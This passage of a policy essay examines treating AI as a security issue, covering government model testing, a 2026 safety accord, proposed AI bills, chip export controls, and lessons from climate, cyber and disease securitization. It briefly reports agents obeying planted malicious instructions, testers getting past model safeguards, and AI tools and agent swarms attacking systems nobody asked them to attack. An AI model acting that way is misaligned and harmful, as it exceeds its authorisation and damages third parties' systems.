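But government work on flaws in AI systems didn't stop. Britain's cybersecurity agency published guidelines for building secure AI systems in November 2023, and the AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried. The American centre found in 2025 that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks. American agents have the same kind of flaw, but the centre published the result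 as part of a case against Chinese AI, which illustrates the specialists' worry. Still, there is better evidence that political attention changed than that research fell. Nobody seems to have compared what governments spend on the two kinds of work.

### Voluntary tests and secret rules

American officials first gained access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements, not security law. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements letting the AI Safety Institute, part of a civilian standards agency, test their models before and after release. That autumn, the institute and its British counterpart tested models from both companies. This is the clearest evidence that a civilian route could work, at least with willing companies.

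The 2026 arrangements involve more security officials and are less open. After Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, the White House completed its voluntary hacking tests in August but did not release them (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions instead of verifiable evidence. NIST, the civilian standards agency, has started a separate programme that grades models on data their developers haven't seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

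On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a safety accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that oversees it. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in December to set up internal safety monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord carries no penalties, and outside audits are a civilian tool that doesn't require an intelligence chief.

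### The warning about encryption

The strongest case for the security route came in the first week of December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. Both now plan to move their own systems to newer, unaffected standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

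Early notice gives banks, hospitals and armies time to change their encryption before criminals or foreign governments find the same weaknesses. Whoever receives it must understand cryptography and be able to keep a secret, and the National Security Agency (NSA) clearly does both. A civilian office with security-cleared staff could also have received the warning, and the safe replacement standards came from the civilian standards agency. But the NSA could more easily judge the danger to military systems.

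Public communication went less smoothly. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the same day the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) describes both notices and the confusion they caused. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

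Withholding the methods is sensible, since publishing them would help attackers, but it leaves almost everyone unable to check how serious the weaknesses are. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it has a reason to want some weaknesses abroad to stay unfixed. The companies' public statement reduces the risk that this will happen, because other countries now know they should change their encryption.

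### A regulator in the Commerce Department

The security route never supplied binding authority, but by December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | Who tests | Main power | Main weakness |
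|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Approval before any release | No Republican sponsor |
| SAFE AI Act (draft by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Blocking release and limiting how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would start after 18 months |

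The SAFE draft goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The draft could also require meaningful human oversight of AI development. Hashim and colleagues think this requirement would let the government ban fully automated AI research. Maloy is the draft's only Republican backer.

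The FRONTIER Act shows how quickly the politics moved. In June, Trahan and Obernolte circulated a draft that would have overridden many state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bill Obernolte introduced in July still aimed at uniform national rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's new version, like the other two proposals, leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

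None of these proposals is law, and each would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. They aren't proof that Congress would have acted in 2023 if safety advocates had gone to it first, because much of their support came from alarm over a run of incidents in 2026. The security route deserves some credit for laying the groundwork, since the SAFE draft would give its new powers to the testing centre that survived under a security-friendly name. Hashim and colleagues also write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already handles releases. If they are right, companies now wait for an approval that no statute requires and no court has reviewed.

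### Gains, duration and costs

| Measure | What it gained | How long it lasted | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty, 2023 | Private reports on large training runs and safety tests | Just under a year | A precedent for using a defence law on AI developers |
| National security memorandum, 2024 | Plans for testing, and limits on military and intelligence uses | Three months before Trump ordered a review | A push for faster military adoption |
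| British institute's new name, 2025 | Possibly some political protection; control research continued | Still in place | Work on bias |
| American institute's new name, 2025 | Possibly its survival, and support from both parties | Still open, but renamed again | Work on fairness; later, open publication and some independence |
| Voluntary tests and accord, 2026 | Hacking tests and a promise of outside audits | Since August and September 2026, with no penalty for leaving the accord | Testing rules that outsiders can't read |
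| Notice of encryption weaknesses, 2026 | Time for defenders to change their systems | A single disclosure so far | Findings that outsiders can't check |

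## Were chip export controls a safety policy, a rivalry policy or both?

The limits on selling chips to China have been the most forceful AI rules to come out of security institutions. American officials designed them to keep China behind, and their stated reasons had little to do with AI escaping human control. Some people who feared an AI catastrophe supported the limits anyway, because they thought a country with a comfortable lead can be careful without falling behind. That argument works only if the leading companies use their lead for safety, which the controls don't require.

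### What the rules restrict

Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and at first BIS refused applications by default. The rule also covers machines for making advanced chips. It applies to foreign factories that use American technology, which matters because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips.

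BIS scores a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it performs per second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The 2022 rule applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS included the second condition because training a large model means spreading the work over thousands of chips that constantly swap results.

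Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing power of its restricted chips but had slower connections. Nvidia could sell them to China for about a year, and DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test and added a measure of performance per square millimetre, so that buyers couldn't get around the rule with many smaller chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a total processing performance of 2,368, just below a new lower threshold of 2,400.

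| Nvidia chip | Score | Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule? | Licence after the 2023 revision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | Not until April 2025 |

The H20 was weak at training models but good at running them, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory. The H20 did this faster than the H100. This became a bigger gap in the export rules once developers found that models gave better answers if they reasoned for longer, because longer reasoning takes a lot more computing power each time a model is run.

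### Four years of reversals

Weeks before the first rule was issued in October, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The National Security Commission on AI had recommended a lead of roughly a couple of generations in chips. Officials justified the rule by citing China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses.

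In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule on the "diffusion" of AI. It gave 18 allies fairly free access to chips, kept the restrictions on China, and capped how many chips most other countries could import. It also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, and set security standards for some large data centres abroad. These security provisions were probably the closest the controls came to a safety policy, because they could help keep model weights from terrorists as well as from China. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements took effect, the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule.

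Trump's policy on selling AI chips to China changed several times. In April 2025 his administration required a licence to export the H20, but by August it had agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. In December Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which scores more than six times as high as the H20, in return for 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 China reportedly cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s.

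A payment to the US Treasury doesn't make a chip less useful for designing weapons or training a dangerous model. The sales make more sense as trade policy, or as part of Howard Lutnick's aim to make Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

### Smuggled and rented chips

A smuggler can set up a company in Malaysia or Singapore, order servers for a data centre that barely exists, and ship them on to China. Little is known about how many AI chips reach China this way. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand did in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle estimate.

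Chinese companies can also get chips by having another company order them. One Chinese company ordered large numbers of chips from TSMC that ended up in processors made by Huawei, which was under American sanctions. BIS responded in January 2025 by telling chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips need a licence unless the customer can show otherwise.

Renting was simpler, and it was legal because the chips were never exported to China. A Chinese developer could use Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips if they are for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also requires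 licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and gives chip factories fewer ways to overcome the 2025 presumption.

The rule's exceptions are good evidence of its purpose. In those five countries, qualifying buyers with American headquarters don't need a licence, but exporters must report the sales. A safety policy would base this exemption on how carefully buyers test their models rather than where they have their head offices. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and that its aim was to protect sensitive technology and national security.

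### Turning a lead into safety

The safety case for the controls has four steps:

1. Chinese developers get fewer advanced chips.
2. With fewer chips, they improve their models more slowly.
3. American developers' lead grows.
4. American developers spend some of that lead on testing their models, fixing them or waiting.

The controls can bring about the first three steps, but the fourth depends on what American companies and their government decide to do.

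| Share of the lead spent on caution | Months of caution | Months of lead left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 10.8 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 |
| 50% | 6 | 6 |
| All of it | 12 | 0 |

Suppose the controls lengthen companies' lead from six months to 12. If companies use 10% of their lead for caution, the controls add 0.6 months of caution, or about 18 days. Without the controls, companies that used half of their six-month lead would have three months for caution, more than twice the 1.2 months they get from 10% of a 12-month lead. Someone who cares mainly about safety might therefore do better to work on raising the share of the lead used for caution than on lengthening the lead.

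Competition between American companies makes the fourth step harder. A company two months ahead of its nearest American competitor can wait only two months before it loses first place, however far behind Chinese companies are. American companies could use the rest of the country's lead over China only if they agreed to slow down together or the government made them.

Supporters of the controls can reply that a lead at least lets a country choose to give some of it up for safety. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, listed chip controls among the measures that safety advocates had supported for this reason. That is a fair point, but the United States already seems to have had a large enough lead to do this. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put American computing power at about ten times China's, with the gap growing. If safety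 work had used 5% of America's computing power, the country would still have had about 9.5 times as much as China. Too small a lead was therefore probably not the main reason companies weren't more careful.

### What have the controls done to Chinese AI?

The controls have clearly limited China's supply of chips, but their effect on its models is much less certain. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China cites an estimate that Huawei will supply 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The estimate compares what the two companies produce, so it leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers bought earlier, smuggled in or rented abroad.

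Chinese models are closer to American ones than these figures suggest. If the computing power behind the best models grows fourfold a year, a country with a tenth as much would be about 20 months behind, all else equal. The best Chinese models with freely available weights are only some months behind, so Chinese developers must be making up for the shortage somehow.

Anthropic says Chinese AI developers are catching up through smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. In July 2026 it said unauthorised distillation was helping Chinese rivals close the gap quickly (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Three American security agencies made a similar accusation in September. China's Commerce Ministry called it groundless and said many AI companies use distillation. Chinese developers'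 own efficiency improvements are another explanation. If distillation or better engineering explains most of the catching up, tighter chip controls will do less than their supporters hope, since neither requires smuggled chips.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the chip export controls a failure in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. Clément Delangue, who runs the model-hosting company Hugging Face, thinks China could catch up with American developers this year. Chhabra (2025), who leads Anthropic's national-security policy, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Nvidia and Anthropic both have a commercial stake in the controls.

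Supporters of the controls can blame any strong Chinese model on leaks, while critics can cite the same model as proof that the controls don't work. DeepSeek's R1 doesn't show which side is right, because its developers used chips that were legal to sell when the 2022 rule was in force. LawAI, a law and AI institute, notes that Amodei cited DeepSeek as a reason to tighten the limits. The November rule is a better test because it closes a large legal route on a known date. If Chinese developers' training runs shrink or their releases slow over the next year, and American developers' don't, the controls are probably working.

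### Self-sufficiency, distrust and containment

Critics argue that the controls speed up China's development of advanced chips, which they are meant to prevent. Chinese companies that can't count on buying from Nvidia have a good reason to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei more money and more users to learn from. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy Nvidia's H20 suggests that it values this effect. But China was trying to make its own chips long before 2022, setting up a national investment fund for chipmaking in 2014, and it would probably have kept going even if the United States had sold it everything it asked for. The controls may have made Chinese buyers more willing to use domestic chips, but they also restrict chipmaking machines, which may have made those chips harder to produce.

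The controls have also given each government new reasons to distrust the other. In 2023 China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. It banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington announced further chip controls, and restricted rare earth exports in 2025. Chinese diplomats had also complained about American restrictions at the Geneva talks on AI, which used some of the little time the two governments spent discussing AI's risks.

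One objection to the controls is that they could make a future AI treaty harder to verify, even if they slow China down in the meantime. Advanced chips are scarce, hard to make and easier to count than software, so inspectors could use them to check whether a country was keeping a promise to limit its training runs. This would be easiest while all countries relied on the same few suppliers. If the controls push China into building a separate supply chain, outsiders will know less about how many chips it has.

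### The researchers' part

Researchers identified where the controls could work. In 2020 Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn of CSET published *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. They pointed out that a handful of democracies made the most important chipmaking machines, and proposed restricting these so that China would have to keep importing advanced chips. The 2022 rule restricted the machines but also blocked the best chips. The difference matters because a supplier has more influence over a customer it still sells to.

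Researchers also developed the broader idea of governing AI through computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because officials can detect it, measure it and restrict access to it, and because few companies supply it. The paper also warns that such policies could harm privacy and concentrate power. Its argument does not depend on China being the target, and the same methods could enforce a limit on American companies.

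Some researchers worked on the controls from inside the government, reportedly including Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan of CSET. Chhabra was a fellow at CSET, then worked on technology for Biden's National Security Council, and then joined Anthropic. By December 2025 he was telling senators that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or fast enough.

The charge that governance researchers helped to build the controls is better supported than most of the charges against them, but their motives are harder to establish. Someone who feared an AI race and someone who wanted to win one could have recommended the same restriction on machines. The rule's official reasons were military, and its text gives little sign that safety was an important motive.

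### Slow down and stay ahead

The clearest attempt so far to combine safety and rivalry aims is Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

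His plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

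Amodei did not want a slowdown by American companies to let China catch up, so he said it should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian states, as quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking machines from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. He believed these measures, together with action against distillation, would widen America's lead significantly over three to five years. Yet he also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

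Two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) also quotes an editorial in the state-run Global Times that called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), technology commentator Xiang Ligang calls it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to slow its progress. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University adds that Anthropic faces growing competition from Chinese open-source models, and that Amodei wants to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced American models and technology to protect his company's advantage.

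Amodei's aims are less contradictory than Xiang suggests, at least at first. If the controls slow Chinese developers by three months a year, American developers could slow down by the same amount and keep their original lead. But this may not give him the "extra year or two" he wants. If the lead is eight months and the controls don't widen it, using all of it would provide at most two-thirds of that time and leave America with no lead. He would need very effective controls or an agreement with China to get the rest.

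The controls may make that agreement harder to reach. According to *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha, Amodei wanted strict verification and wanted any global slowdown to protect the lead of America and its allies, at least in the near term. To Beijing, this looks like agreeing to stay in second place. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to computing power.

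In its paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that a large American lead would strengthen efforts to work with Chinese experts on safety. It might, if China concluded that it couldn't win and preferred an agreement to a race. But Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that Beijing could instead see a huge American lead as a reason to act against Taiwan or American AI companies before it was too late. Hendrycks and colleagues described a similar danger when they predicted that states would sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence.

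In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) assume that China will never accept a deal that makes it permanently second. They would use the threat of slowing China's AI to get a deal that binds both countries. This differs from Amodei's use of the controls, because a threat works only if the United States is willing to drop it in return for a deal.

Small agreements don't need such a bargain. The two governments set up their AI dialogue while the chip controls were in force, and Amodei told CBS News that a treaty against using AI for bioterrorism was probably possible. Limits on the most powerful models are much harder to agree on, because China would be giving up the chance to catch up. Washington could offer to license chips for Chinese laboratories that admitted inspectors and accepted the same limits as American ones. This would be hard to get through Congress,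 and inspectors might miss a secret data centre. But like a safety policy, the licence would depend on how a laboratory behaved rather than where it was headquartered.

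## What happened when climate, cyberspace and disease were treated as security threats?

Security language brought all three problems more attention, but governments responded to each differently. They took few emergency measures against climate change. They built military hacking forces to operate in cyberspace, which sometimes made ordinary computers less safe. Governments also sent soldiers to respond to disease and used emergency powers on a huge scale during the COVID-19 pandemic.

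These older cases offer some evidence about what follows a securitizing move. For each, it helps to ask who made the move, whether the audience accepted it, which measures followed, and whether they helped.

### Deudney's warning about the environment

As the Cold War ended, several American writers and politicians proposed treating environmental damage as a threat to national security. Jessica Tuchman Mathews's essay "Redefining Security" was among the best known of these proposals. CNAS's *Reading Old Magazines* (2009) traces the think tank's natural resources programme to the debate she helped to start. Congress approved $200 million to monitor and study the environment using military facilities.

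Daniel Deudney, a political scientist then at Princeton, objected to treating environmental damage as a national security threat in a 1990 article and in a shorter version the next year. National security had traditionally meant protection from organised violence, and he gave four reasons why environmental damage was different. First, diseases and earthquakes kill people too, and if every cause of harm counts as a security threat, the term becomes useless. Second, pollution spreads regardless of borders, and the people who cause it often live in the same country as its victims. Third, environmental damage is rarely intended, unlike the harm armies do. Fourth, military organisations are secretive and hierarchical, whereas protecting the environment requires farmers, builders and factory owners to change how they work.

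Deudney also thought that the public soon loses patience in a crisis and that crash programmes are often bad, citing America's failed plans for synthetic fuels in the 1970s. He feared that nationalism would lead people to blame foreigners, so that Americans might care more about deforestation in Brazil than about restoring their own forests.

AI raises a similar concern, because American companies build the most capable models while framing AI as a race draws attention to Chinese ones. Deudney's point about intention applies to some of AI's dangers, such as loss of control, but not to deliberate misuse.

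The Clinton administration linked the environment to security. Its new offices included an environmental directorate at the National Security Council and an environmental-security office at the Pentagon, according to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. These offices gave environmental problems a place in security institutions without giving anyone emergency powers.

The political scientist Marc Levy thought that calling ozone depletion a security threat might have done harm. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?* reports his suggestion that the American response worked well partly because people saw ozone depletion as a public-health and chemical problem. He argued that a security alarm can draw attention to the cost of acting as well as to the danger. His explanation is plausible, though DuPont's expectation of selling substitutes for CFCs may have mattered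 more.

### Climate change: many warnings, few emergency powers

In April 2007 a group of retired American generals and admirals called climate change a "threat multiplier" that would make unstable regions less stable. They were writing for the CNA Corporation, a research organisation that works mainly for the US Navy. The same week, Britain brought the subject to the UN Security Council for the first time. According to Grauvogel's *Securitization of Climate Change*, the British argued that warming could threaten international peace by worsening border disputes, shortages, migration and humanitarian crises.

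The UN Security Council was divided over whether to treat climate change as a security threat. China and many developing countries said the issue belonged in UN bodies where every country has a vote, and a Council session on it ended without a joint statement. The Council agreed on a cautious statement in 2011, but in 2021 Russia vetoed a resolution that would have made climate change a regular part of the Council's work on preventing conflict. Several Western governments and their armed forces did accept that climate change was a security threat, and wrote it into their security strategies.

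Scholars who looked for emergency measures on climate change mostly didn't find them. Oels (2012) found no evidence of extraordinary measures or undemocratic procedures, and concluded that by the Copenhagen School's standards the securitization of climate change had failed. *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change?* (2013) gives the failure to expand and extend the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, as an example of how little governments did. McDonald (2024), in *Emergency measures?*, points out that terrorism became a prominent security issue for Western states in the early 2000s, although climate change is clearly the more fundamental threat to life.

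In *Environmental security and climate change* (2008), Maria Julia Trombetta argued that when governments treat the environment as a security matter, security practice itself shifts from emergency action toward prevention and management. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012) likewise found that apocalyptic images of climate change rarely led to exceptional measures and instead supported risk management. Corry would call this riskification rather than securitization.

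Much of this disagreement is about definitions, but some of it is practical. According to McDonald (2025) in *The Climate Change Security Nexus*, critical security scholars remain divided over whether anyone should link climate change to security at all.

Calling climate change a security threat did little to protect climate policy from party politics. President Obama ordered agencies to plan for climate change as a security matter in 2016, and Trump revoked the order six months later. Biden issued a new order linking climate to security in 2021, and Trump revoked it on the same day he revoked Biden's order on AI. Trump also declared a national energy emergency that day to speed up production of fuels including oil, gas and coal.

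In December 2022, European governments took an emergency measure to speed up permits for wind and solar power, using a procedure that bypasses the European Parliament. The measure helped the climate, but the governments were responding to Russia, which had cut gas supplies after invading Ukraine months earlier. Fifteen years of warnings about warming had not led them to take such a step.

Military planning for floods and droughts did little to reduce emissions, which kept rising worldwide. The biggest progress came from ordinary economic policy. Solar panels became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s, mainly because governments subsidised them and manufacturers learned to mass-produce them.

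### Cyberspace: disasters that had not happened

Computer experts made one of the first securitizing moves in cyberspace. In 1991 an American scientific board warned that terrorists might soon do "more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". Politicians, companies and journalists later took up the theme, often by predicting an "electronic Pearl Harbor".

In their 1998 book, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde dismissed the Pentagon's warnings about hackers as an attempted securitization with no wider effects. Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, argued that the attempt had since succeeded. They cited President Clinton's commission on critical infrastructure, the prominence of cyber security in the Department of Homeland Security, President Bush's 2003 strategy for cyberspace, and a NATO-backed defence centre in Estonia. Their test is easier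 to pass than the one Oels applied to climate change, because a government can open an office without breaking any rules, and Clinton's environmental offices would also pass it.

Hansen and Nissenbaum described three ways in which people turn computer problems into security problems. One, which they called hypersecuritization, relies on scenarios that have never happened, in which many disasters set each other off almost at once. In a 1996 RAND exercise, for example, Russians looted Western banks electronically, viruses crashed planes and trains, and airbases lost power. Unlike people who warned about nuclear war during the Cold War, who could point to Hiroshima, those who warned about cyber disaster had no precedent, so critics could easily accuse them of exaggerating. But the predicted damage was so great that ignoring the warnings also seemed reckless.

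Warnings that AI could cause human extinction have the same problem in an extreme form, since nobody could cite an earlier extinction as proof.

Hansen and Nissenbaum's second category, everyday security practices, links these large scenarios to ordinary experience. Someone who has had a credit card number stolen may find it easier to believe that hackers could rob a whole bank. Officials also told people that their carelessness endangered everyone, because attackers could take over a badly protected home computer and use it against others. FBI officials suggested licences for computer owners, like those for drivers.

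Technification, the remaining category, means presenting an issue as one that only technical experts can handle, which makes political choices look neutral. Hansen and Nissenbaum warn against confusing it with desecuritization, because handing a security problem to engineers doesn't open it to public debate.

Muller sees a related danger in Britain's merging of AI with cyber security. She argues that reliance on technical experts and industry partners can narrow debate about AI, and that British policy has drawn heavily on the visions of companies such as OpenAI. Outsiders couldn't check the encryption warning of December 2026, for example, which shows how hard such reliance is to avoid.

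### From Estonia to the cyber commands

In spring 2007 Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, its capital. Ethnic Russians protested, and attackers then overwhelmed the websites of the Estonian president, parliament, newspapers and two largest banks. Estonia's defence minister called it "a national security situation", and other officials blamed the Russian government. *The New York Times* described the attacks as the first real war in cyberspace.

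NATO members were less convinced. They sent experts and later backed the defence centre in Tallinn, but they didn't treat the attacks as grounds for collective defence. Hansen and Nissenbaum explain that nobody could prove the Russian government was responsible, since the traffic came from hijacked computers in about 50 countries. The attackers also left the power grid and other critical systems alone, and a British newspaper remarked that no one in Estonia had died.

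Military cyber forces grew quickly afterwards. The United States opened its Cyber Command in 2010, and by 2018 it had 133 teams with about 6,000 people. China formed a force for space, cyber and electronic warfare at the end of 2015, and Britain announced its National Cyber Force in 2020.

Frightening scenarios didn't necessarily cause the militarization of cyberspace. Armies wanted to hack because hacking is useful. By 2010, Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, had damaged equipment at an Iranian uranium plant.

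The same interest in attack made some computers less safe. The NSA found a serious flaw in Microsoft's Windows and kept it secret for years to use it for spying. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting it. The next month, hackers whom American and British officials linked to North Korea used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry reached about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of NHS trusts in England. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it. They would have had years to do so if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it.

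In 2012, US Defence Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". The same year, the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that no cyberattack had ever been an act of war, and that cyberattacks were better understood as sabotage, espionage or subversion. Later attacks did serious damage, including one that cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for several hours in 2015, but none has been as destructive as RAND's scenario.

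Better defences may partly explain why the predicted disaster hasn't happened, so the warnings weren't necessarily foolish. Still, its absence suggests caution about scenarios based only on imagination. The concern over Anthropic's Mythos model had a firmer basis because the model had already found real flaws in software.

### AIDS at the Security Council

In January 2000, Vice President Al Gore chaired the Security Council's first debate on a health issue and presented AIDS as a security threat. That July, the Council accepted much of the argument in Resolution 1308, which warned that the epidemic could endanger stability and security if unchecked. The resolution's practical requests were modest, mainly training peacekeepers to prevent infection and offering them voluntary tests.

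Wenham (2019), in *The oversecuritization of global health*, explains why AIDS looked like a security problem. As many as half the soldiers in some African armies had the virus, and people feared that states might become unstable as the epidemic overwhelmed public services. She cites research that found these wider social effects had not yet appeared. Colin McInnes and Simon Rushton, in *HIV/AIDS and securitization theory*, found that the securitization of HIV/AIDS was much more complicated than most accounts suggest.

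The security scholar Stefan Elbe had argued for recognising the link between HIV/AIDS and security, partly so that the international response would match the size of the epidemic, and partly because armies were helping to spread the virus and could help to stop it. In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* he wrote that security language could bring money and attention, but could also give a larger role to military and intelligence organisations with the power to override patients' civil liberties. Governments might help other countries only when it served their own interests, or treat soldiers and elites before everyone else. Calling the disease an overwhelming threat could also increase the stigma against patients. Elbe concluded that securitization theory couldn't settle whether the benefits were worth these risks.

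Security was also only one of several arguments for action on AIDS. Rushton's *Framing AIDS* examines how major international statements presented the disease as a matter of security, development or human rights. When President Bush proposed America's largest AIDS programme in 2003, he called it "a work of mercy", and Congress approved it through ordinary legislation. The programme has paid to treat millions of people. Patients' groups had campaigned for generic drugs, which made treatment far cheaper. Gore's debate may have helped make AIDS a priority, but the measures that saved the most lives didn't depend on emergency powers.

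### Who gets the vaccine?

Governments presented pandemic influenza as a danger to everyone, and especially to travel and trade. Their defence against it depended on countries sending virus samples to laboratories linked to the World Health Organization (WHO), where scientists tracked changes in the virus and prepared vaccines. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia, one of the countries worst hit by H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending samples.

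Indonesia had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian sample. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that poor countries supplied viruses to a system that produced vaccines they couldn't afford. She also suspected that the United States might use samples to make weapons. Other governments replied that withholding samples put the whole world, including Indonesia, at risk.

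Appeals to global security didn't settle the dispute over sharing influenza viruses, but bargaining helped. In 2011 WHO members agreed on a framework for sharing them. Manufacturers that use the system contribute to its costs, and those that receive samples promise benefits in return, such as a share of their vaccines in a pandemic.

Indonesia's refusal suggests that a government may withhold help against a shared danger until it gets something in exchange. China's position on AI is similar in one respect, since it combines calls for safety with demands for access to technology. But vaccines are easier to trade than advanced chips, because they don't strengthen a rival's army.

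### Soldiers against Ebola

In September 2014 the Security Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. About 130 countries sponsored Resolution 2177, a record at the time. It asked governments to send help and to lift travel restrictions, but set no penalties for those that refused.

During the Ebola outbreak, Britain, China, France, the United States and other countries sent soldiers, who built treatment centres, trained health workers and helped to organise the response. Wenham reports that governments turned to the soldiers after civilian efforts had failed, and that people generally considered the soldiers pivotal in ending the outbreak. Some help arrived too late. *The New York Times* found in 2015 that nine of the 11 treatment centres American forces built in Liberia had never had an Ebola patient, because cases had already fallen.

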